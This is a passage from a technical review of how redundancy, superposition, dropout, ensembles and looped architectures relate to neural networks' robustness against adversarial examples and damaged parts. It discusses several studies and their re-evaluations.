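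When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. This follows almost directly from the design, because the scores then rank the classes in the same order as the evidence. But it shows that the task has no other weakness an attacker could exploit.

The researchers then varied the number of classes at two widths and measured robust accuracy, the share of examples the network classified correctly under attack.

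| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls steeply from left to right in each row. The columns further right also have more classes, which could make the task harder, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, since robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. At the same ratio, greater width also improved robust accuracy, except where there was no superposition.

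In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks that moved an input between two of the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. When directions overlap, the same kind of attack also changes the evidence for classes other than the original and new answers.

### Why an attack on one network can fool another

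An attack designed for one network often fools another that was trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the training data. If two features often occur together, interference between them raises the training loss, so training tends to arrange their directions to reduce it. Networks trained on the same data may therefore end up with similar overlaps between features.

In their linear toy network, the best attack from class *j* to class *t* changes each input in proportion to

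*v*ᵢ · (*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ),

where *v*ᵢ is the direction that input *i* adds to the compressed layer, and the *w*'s are the directions that the network uses to score the two classes. Rotating all the directions together leaves these products unchanged. Two networks can therefore have completely different activity in their individual units and still be open to exactly the same attack.

The researchers tested this by training ten networks on each of three kinds of data and trying attacks from one network on another. When the inputs were independent of one another, training could arrange the classes in many ways, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When each input usually occurred with one partner, 33% of attacks carried over. In the third kind of data, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. This nearly fixed the arrangement, and 98% of attacks carried over.

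A standard attack program that searches for the most damaging change found almost the same changes as the formula. The two sets of changes had an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. This match is weaker evidence about superposition than it looks because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, with or without overlap. The experiment with three kinds of data is more informative because it changed the arrangement and measured the result.

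Separately trained pathways may therefore share a weakness even if neither is a copy of the other, which would limit the benefit of combining them.

### Interference in trained image classifiers

The idea is harder to test in ordinary classifiers because researchers do not know which features the networks have learned. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition indirectly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions and reconstructs a layer's activity by combining only a few of them at a time. Reconstruction should be harder if the layer packs in more features.

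Gorton and Lewis applied the method to versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. With the same number of directions available for each network, the autoencoder reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks with less error. They infer that robust networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of another change that would explain the result. But lower reconstruction error doesn't show that distinct features overlap less, because more redundant activity would also be easier to reconstruct, and Carletti and colleagues had found that adversarially trained networks have more similar feature maps.

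Gorton and Lewis also compared how many of the autoencoder's features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, an attack that worked in many small steps raised the average from 126 to 351. A cruder, one-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many interfering features, although the extra activity could also result from the misclassification.

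Stevinson and colleagues had more control over the packing. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the directions of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In one attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car, the score for "horse" fell and the score for "ship" rose, as predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

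The high correlation is partly built in, because ten scores calculated from only two numbers cannot change independently of one another. More importantly, widening the layer barely made the networks more robust:

| Dimensions for 10 classes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
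| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues take these figures as evidence that a general lack of capacity is not the cause of the networks' vulnerability, since capacity affected performance on corrupted images but hardly affected performance under attack. The figures are also evidence against superposition in this layer as the main cause, because attacks still succeeded on most images when every class had its own dimension and overlap was unnecessary. The weakness may come from superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or from something else. Interference in the last layer seems to influence the form of a successful attack more than whether one exists.

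### Fragile features as a rival explanation

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that images contain patterns that help predict the label but are so faint that a small change can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy is likely to use these non-robust features because they improve its accuracy, even though people can't see or interpret them.

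In one of their experiments, they altered pictures slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the wrong class. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat" after altering it so that the network classified it as a cat. A second network trained only on these mislabelled pictures still learned to classify many ordinary pictures correctly. The slight alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify real cats.

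A simple classifier shows that fragile features can cause the weakness without superposition. Suppose ear shape is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a faint texture is +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. Each has its own dimension, and the network computes

score = shape + 20 × texture,

which is 2 for cats and −2 for dogs. Lowering the texture of a cat picture by just over 0.1 makes the score negative. A network that relied on ear shape alone would withstand any change shorter than 1. Fragility here comes from the faintness of the pattern and the large weight on it, and the two features do not interfere at all.

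Stevinson and colleagues' toy task shows the reverse. Every input is real evidence about the right answer, and none is designed to be fainter than the others. The attacks succeed only because the network compresses the evidence into too few dimensions. Either cause is therefore sufficient without the other. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as an addition to existing explanations, and claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

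Both causes can also operate in the same network, where they may be hard to separate. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled pictures, suggesting that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features. Attacks that carry over between networks do not show which cause is responsible either, since networks trained on the same data could learn the same fragile patterns and the same overlaps.

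Other researchers question how well defined the category of fragile features is. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features are small parts of patterns people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful enough to count as features, since a network that learns only from useful features should form good representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. An attacker needs only one of these weaknesses, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

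### What adversarial training removes

The number of features a network stores may link the two explanations. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space.

Elimadi tested this in the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 to make them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them fragile. He counted a feature as dropped if the length of its direction fell below 0.01. At all four sparsity levels, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 fragile features. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped no features, so the network could have stored all 100.

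The design makes this outcome quite likely. At the highest sparsity, the attack was roughly five times as large as a fragile feature's whole value, so it could overwrite any of these features completely. Dropping them also raised the loss only slightly, because the robust features were 30 times as large and the loss was squared error. Elimadi chose the sparsity range because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there, and he calls his division into robust and fragile features an approximation. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that it explains what happens in networks trained on photographs.

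If training against attacks makes a network drop fragile features, lower superposition may be partly a side effect of robustness. In the cat-and-dog classifier, dropping the texture feature makes the network about ten times as hard to fool, even though there was no superposition to reduce. So when training against attacks makes a network more robust, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from less overlap between features and how much from losing fragile ones.

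Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, present evidence that the number of features doesn't always fall. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate a layer's effective number of features from how evenly the features share its activity. If four features each account for a quarter of the activity, the effective number is 4. If one accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, it is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is the effective number divided by the number of units.

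Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained several kinds of image classifier. When the task had only two classes, the effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas one without spare capacity has to reduce the number of features it uses.

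This contradicts the simple prediction that greater robustness always requires less superposition. It less clearly contradicts the interference account, because a layer with unused dimensions can add features without increasing overlap. The result also seems to conflict with what Gorton and Lewis found in ResNet18. Their networks classified ImageNet photographs, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so both results could be right if harder tasks leave fewer unused dimensions. But the studies also used different measures, and neither measured overlap directly.

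These estimates depend on the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues found that when the penalty on activity was too weak, the feature count kept growing as they gave the autoencoder more directions, because it split single features into several. They recommend using the estimates to compare networks measured in the same way, not as literal counts. They also say their results do not establish that superposition causes vulnerability. To show that, researchers would have to change superposition directly and measure the effect on robustness.

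### Spare room or spare copies

The strong hypothesis holds that redundancy limits worst-case damage, including damage from altered inputs. Superposition is a reason to doubt this when the only evidence of redundancy is that many units carry each feature. Those units may also carry many other features, and an attacker can use the overlap to change one feature's readout by altering the others. The toy experiments are good evidence that this can happen, but how much it contributes to the adversarial weakness of large trained networks is unknown.

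Redundant copies of a feature also take up space that a network could use for other features. When Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with dropout, the effective number of features fell by up to half, and it fell most in narrow networks. They suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, which leaves less room for others. Any redundancy the networks gained came with lower accuracy.

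Suppose the layer holding the three features at 120 degrees grows from two units to four. If the new units are copies of the old ones and the readout averages each pair, every feature still interferes with the others by −0.5, and the network is exactly as easy to attack as before. If three of the four units instead carry one feature each and the fourth stays idle, the interference disappears. The best attack on a readout is then about 18% less effective, without any duplication. However, this layer is more fragile than the one with copies when a unit fails, because losing any of its three active units erases a feature completely.

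## Does adding redundancy on purpose make networks more stable?

Some researchers have deliberately changed a network's redundancy and then disturbed the network, to separate the effect of redundancy from that of size or training. They have trained networks with parts missing, combined several networks into one system, and altered the internal structure of a single network.

### Training with parts missing

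Dropout randomly switches off units during training and scales up the ones that stay on, so that the average signal is unchanged. After training, all the units stay on. Suppose again that two redundant units, *a* and *b*, both carry the number *x*, and that the correct output is also *x*. Dropout switches each unit off half the time and doubles its signal when it stays on.

| Weights on *a* and *b* | Output with both on | Only *a* on | Only *b* on | Both off | Average squared error |
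|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −4 | 2*x* | 10*x* | −8*x* | 0 | 41*x*² |
| 1 and 0 | 2*x* | 2*x* | 0 | 0 | *x*² |
| ½ and ½ | 2*x* | *x* | *x* | 0 | 0.5*x*² |

Without dropout, all three pairs of weights give exactly *x*. Dropout favours the even split, which also limits the damage if either unit later fails. The number of copies is the same in every row, so dropout can improve tolerance of missing units without adding redundancy. This may be why Nanda and colleagues found that dropout hardly changed diffused redundancy.

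The even split gives no protection against an altered input. If the alteration makes both units carry *x* + *δ*, all three networks output *x* + *δ*.

Dropout can even favour a network that is easier to attack. The earlier cat-and-dog classifier, whose score was shape + 20 × texture, gives the same scores on ordinary pictures as one whose score is 2 × shape. If dropout switches each feature off half the time, the average squared error is 4 for the classifier that uses shape alone and 2 for the one that also uses texture, because the latter doesn't depend on a single feature. But the classifier that uses texture is about ten times as easy to fool. The example shows that tolerating missing parts and resisting attack can require opposite choices, but it is artificial, and dropout in a real network need not have this effect.

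Stochastic depth applies the same idea to residual networks by randomly skipping whole blocks during training. If the chance of skipping rises evenly from almost zero at the first block to one half at the last, a network with 54 blocks runs about 40 of them at each training step. Veit and colleagues found that a network trained this way tolerated deleted blocks only slightly better than an ordinary residual network.

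LayerDrop randomly skips whole transformer layers during training so that engineers can later remove layers without retraining the model. Engineers who expect faulty hardware can also simulate its faults during training. Neither method makes the network larger, so any gain in tolerance doesn't come from extra parts. These methods prepare a network for the kind of damage simulated in training, and they reduce the average error over random damage. A network could have a low average error and still depend on a super weight, a single weight whose removal severely damages the model's output.

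### Combining weak defences

The simplest way to add different parts with the same function is to run several networks or checks side by side. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences against adversarial images produces a strong one. All their tests used adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and plan around it, rather than static attackers, who don't know about it.

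One defence, called feature squeezing, classifies each image three times: unaltered, with fewer colours, and smoothed. It rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Its designers expected the two altered versions to complement each other, since reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Against attackers who did not adapt to the defence, the system correctly sorted 99.74% of a mixed set of ordinary and attacked images.

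The second defence combines a general classifier with many specialists that each distinguish only some of the classes. The third combines three separately designed detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it. He and colleagues measured the change an adaptive attacker needed to make to an image as the length of a vector, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Combined defence | Images | Average change without the defence | Average change with it |
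|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colours and smoothing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Fewer colours and smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| General classifier and specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations made attacks harder, but the changes needed to fool the network were still small. Most of the gain from feature squeezing came from reducing the colours. On the digits, this alone raised the necessary change to 3.86. On CIFAR-10, the figure for reduced colours alone was 0.95, higher than for the combination. These figures are the smallest changes that a search found, so a better search might have found smaller ones.

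The gain from the specialists may be overstated. Attacks on them had to produce a particular wrong digit, while the figure of 1.38 seems to come from attacks that could produce any wrong digit, which is easier. The combined systems also contained more networks or checks than the undefended ones, but this favours the combinations, so it doesn't weaken the negative result.

To find out why the three detectors added so little, He and colleagues designed attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the others. Attacks designed for either of two detectors also got past the third at least 92% of the time, so the third added little protection. Attacks designed for the third got past each of the other two only about 20% of the time, so the detectors had partly different weaknesses. An attack aimed at all three at once still succeeded with a small change to the input. An attacker doesn't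 need attacks on one part to transfer to the others if a single search can find a change that works on all of them.

*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic, arguing that two or three defences are too few to stop every kind of attack, but that weak defences can complement one another as their number and diversity grow. Its system trains each classifier on differently transformed images and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Adding classifiers would help if their weaknesses differed substantially, but any test of that claim would have to include an adaptive attacker.

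### Training networks to differ

Some researchers have tried to make the members of an ensemble fail on different inputs. According to *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020), several of these methods share the aim of preventing an attack that fools one member from fooling others. One method trains the members so that the change to an input that most increases one member's error reduces another's.

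In the earlier linear example, this would work very well. A single pathway had weights *s* + *n*, where *s* reads the real evidence and *n* is irrelevant, and an attacker needed a change of length 0.32*m*. If a second pathway has weights *s* − *n*, the two average to exactly *s*, and the attacker needs the full *m*. Two opposed pathways are better than nine unrelated ones, which raised the necessary change only to 0.71*m*. In a real network, however, the direction of the most damaging change varies from image to image and as the attack proceeds, so two networks with opposite weaknesses at the original image may have the same weakness a short distance away.

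Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained networks to give the same right answer but divide the remaining probability differently among the wrong ones. Given a picture of a dog, for example, two networks might each assign "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first might divide the remaining 0.3 among car, frog and ship, and the second among plane, truck and cat. An attack that pushes the first network towards "frog" may then have less effect on the second.

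Their training method makes the ensemble's average prediction less confident and rewards differences between the members' probabilities for wrong classes. They tested it on three small residual networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The attacks in this table could change each colour value by up to 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training of the three networks | Error on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.01 | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.02 |
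|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 6.78% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| With less confidence | 6.74% | 43.2% | 26.8% |
| With less confidence and more diversity | 6.56% | 48.4% | 30.4% |

The compared models were the same size and had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images, so this comparison is cleaner than one between an ensemble and a single network. But most of the apparent gain came from the first part of the method. At the larger limit, accuracy under attack rose by 23.8 percentage points, and 20.2 of those points came without any direct reward for diversity. Pang and colleagues note that diversity increased in that case too, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the first part.

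*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested the ensemble and concluded that it was not robust. Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness, because an attack may miss harmful changes that do exist. Most attacks search for these changes by following the gradient of the network's error. If a defence makes the gradient uninformative, the attack fails even though the network is no more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

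*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also examines an ensemble that uses redundancy as an error-correcting code. Each class has a codeword of 0s and 1s, each classifier predicts one digit, and the system chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted digits. If every pair of codewords differs in at least seven digits, the system still gives the right answer when up to three classifiers are wrong. The ensemble's designers gave the classifiers different tasks so that an attack on one would be less likely to work on the others.

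One paper reported nearly 40% accuracy even when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half its full range. That figure is a sign of gradient masking rather than real robustness, because such an attacker could turn every image into the same plain grey, leaving the system no way to tell them apart. The paper's error-correcting code can correct any three errors, but a single altered image can still cause four.

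*DVERGE* (2020) changes the training images instead. According to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), each network trains on images that carry fragile patterns taken from the other networks. For instance, a program might alter a picture of a dog slightly so that the activity in one layer of network A resembles its activity for a cat. Network B must still classify the picture as a dog, so it learns to ignore patterns that would mislead A. This method is a poor test of redundancy because it closely resembles adversarial training with attacks on other networks. Any gain in the ensemble's robustness could come from differences between its members or from each member learning to ignore fragile patterns.

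### An ensemble inside one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble out of a single network by adding redundancy to its input and its readouts. They gave the network several versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise and small shifts. They also trained a separate readout at each of several layers and combined their predictions.

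They argue that layers make partly different mistakes under attack. When an attack made a network classify a dog as a car, the activity in its intermediate layers still mostly resembled the activity that a picture of a dog produces. But that attack targeted only the final answer, so the result doesn't show whether another attack could also mislead the intermediate layers.

To combine the readouts, Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule that stops one very confident member from deciding the result. Suppose two readouts give "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 0, while an attack makes a third give "cat" 0 and "dog" 10. The plain averages are 1.3 for "cat" and 3.3 for "dog", so the attack succeeds. Their rule first subtracts each readout's highest logit from all its logits:

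| Readout | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | −2 |
| Third, under attack | −10 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | −2 |

The rule next subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes nothing here because both are zero. It then takes the median of each column, or another value near the top, and "cat" scores highest. The system's reported accuracy under attack was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Either would have been among the best results at the time.

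In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the system with the published code and retested it against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| The attack used in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
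| Stronger attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The second row is close to the results expected from the published code. The 72% figure came from a larger or longer-trained version that its designers hadn't released. The last row shows that most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking by the random changes and the combining rule. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that rule with a plain average, they could find harmful changes more easily. Many of these also fooled the original system, so the rule had often made harmful changes harder to find without making them harmless.

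They also tested the original attack on a version of the system modified so that every image had a harmful change nearby. The attack passed only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to test the defence properly.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation contained a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. They are imprecise because they are based on only 100 images per data set, but the fall from about 62% to 11% is far larger than the uncertainty. Some protection may remain, but measuring it would require testing an undefended version of the same network in the same way.

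Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, methods that prove a limit on the damage an attack can do, and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing is itself a kind of ensemble, because it runs one network on many noisy copies of an image, often about a thousand, and returns the most common answer.

Randomised smoothing works even though every vote comes from the same network. The attacker has to choose a change before the defence draws its noise, and the noise is independent from one run to the next. If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ* and the winning class would get 84% of the votes in the long run, no change shorter than *σ* can alter the result. At 97.7%, the limit is 2*σ*. These limits hold because the noise is normally distributed, so a short change to the image can shift only a limited share of the noisy copies across the boundary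 between two classes. The network also has to classify noisy images well, which requires training on them. The protection comes from the noise and the training, while extra runs only make the estimate of the vote more certain.

### Reducing overlap in attention

Redundancy can also vary inside one network of fixed size. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) studied this in small vision transformers that sort photographs into 100 classes, measuring how much the attention patterns of different patches overlap within a head. When overlap is high, many patches draw on the same few places, which is closer to a shared dependence than to having backups. Ponnock predicted that reducing the overlap would make the networks more robust.

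The networks had learned to copy another network's attention patterns, and their overlap averaged 0.468. Networks that had started from that other network's weights and then trained freely averaged 0.513. Ponnock added a penalty on overlap at four strengths and trained three networks at each. He then tested them on drawings, artworks, unusually difficult photographs and a new set of ordinary photographs. He measured robustness as accuracy on these images divided by accuracy on the original kind, comparing saved versions of the networks that performed about equally well on ordinary images.

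| Strength of penalty | Change in overlap | Change in robustness, each pair at its own accuracy level | Change in robustness, all networks at 82.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | −0.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 0.3 | −0.0038 | +0.8 points | +0.8 points |
| 1.0 | −0.0100 | +0.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 3.0 | −0.0247 | 0.0 points | −0.6 points |

The strongest penalty reduced overlap by just over half of the 0.0445 gap between the two kinds of network, but robustness did not change in any consistent way. The experiment isolates overlap unusually well because size and accuracy were equal and little else about the attention patterns changed.

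But the overlap changed by only about 5% of its starting value. The results also varied a lot between runs. At the strongest penalty, robustness rose by 1.7 points in one network and fell by 1.6 in another. The 95% intervals for the averages extend 2.6 to 7.7 points in each direction, so an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Ponnock therefore claims only that he detected no response. He didn't test adversarial changes or deleted parts, or vary how much different heads or layers duplicate one another.

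Training time had a much clearer effect. In one network, overlap had settled by epoch 24 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but between epochs 119 and 174, accuracy on ordinary images rose by 1.2 points and robustness by 3.5. So robustness can improve substantially while this kind of redundancy stays the same. Experiments on redundancy should therefore compare networks at a similar stage of training. One of Ponnock's networks trailed its freely trained counterpart by 5.8 points when training stopped early, but by only 0.4 when training ran to the end.

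### Reusing one block

A network can also repeat layers exactly by design, as in a looped language model, which runs the same block of layers several times with the same weights. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared two looped models with an ordinary model and a "grown" one. The grown model started shallow, and its trainers repeatedly duplicated layers in the middle, then let the copies develop separately. Each of the four models ran 24 layers in total, and the layers were as wide as those of a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model.

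| Model | Layers with their own weights | Accuracy on LAMBADA before any swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 50.1% |
| Grown | 24 | 51.4% |
| Looped only in the middle | 12 | 47.5% |
| Fully looped | 4 | 42.4% |

Kapl and colleagues then swapped layers in the middle of each model. The fully looped model lost considerably more accuracy than the others, both on LAMBADA and on a task that requires tracking the values of variables. The model that looped only in the middle tolerated swaps about as well as the ordinary and grown models. All the models were equally deep, but the fully looped model had fewer separate weights and lower accuracy to begin with, which may partly explain its extra fragility. The grown model had the same number of weights as the ordinary one and nearly the same accuracy, and having been grown by duplication gave it no clear advantage in this test.

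The result is unsurprising because the repeated blocks in a looped model run in sequence, each receiving the previous one's output. They are therefore not spare copies like parallel blocks, which receive the same input and can replace one another. Suppose the model has to find *h*, given that *h* = *c*, *c* = *a* and *a* = 9, and each run of the block follows one link. The model needs every run to reach 9, even though the runs use identical weights. The layers inside the block may also have different jobs that depend on their order. If the second layer prepares information for the third, swapping them disrupts that step no matter how many times the block repeats.

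A model that works in successive steps isn't always fragile. If each step halves the remaining error, six steps reduce it to 1/64 of its original size and five reduce it to 1/32. Losing one step would then do little damage, as long as the others still work on the inputs they receive.

Other results from Kapl and colleagues suggest that the repeated blocks perform successive steps. Later layers changed the prediction more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary model. In the grown models, running a middle block of four layers one extra time improved accuracy on some tasks, and the best number of extra runs doubled accuracy on one word-copying task. Repeating a block would be unlikely to help this much if the block were only a spare. More than two extra runs brought no further improvement and often reduced accuracy.

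Reusing weights also lets a single fault affect several steps of the computation, though Kapl and colleagues didn't test this. If a memory error corrupts a weight in the fully looped model, the same error recurs in all six runs of the block. In the ordinary model, it would affect only one layer.
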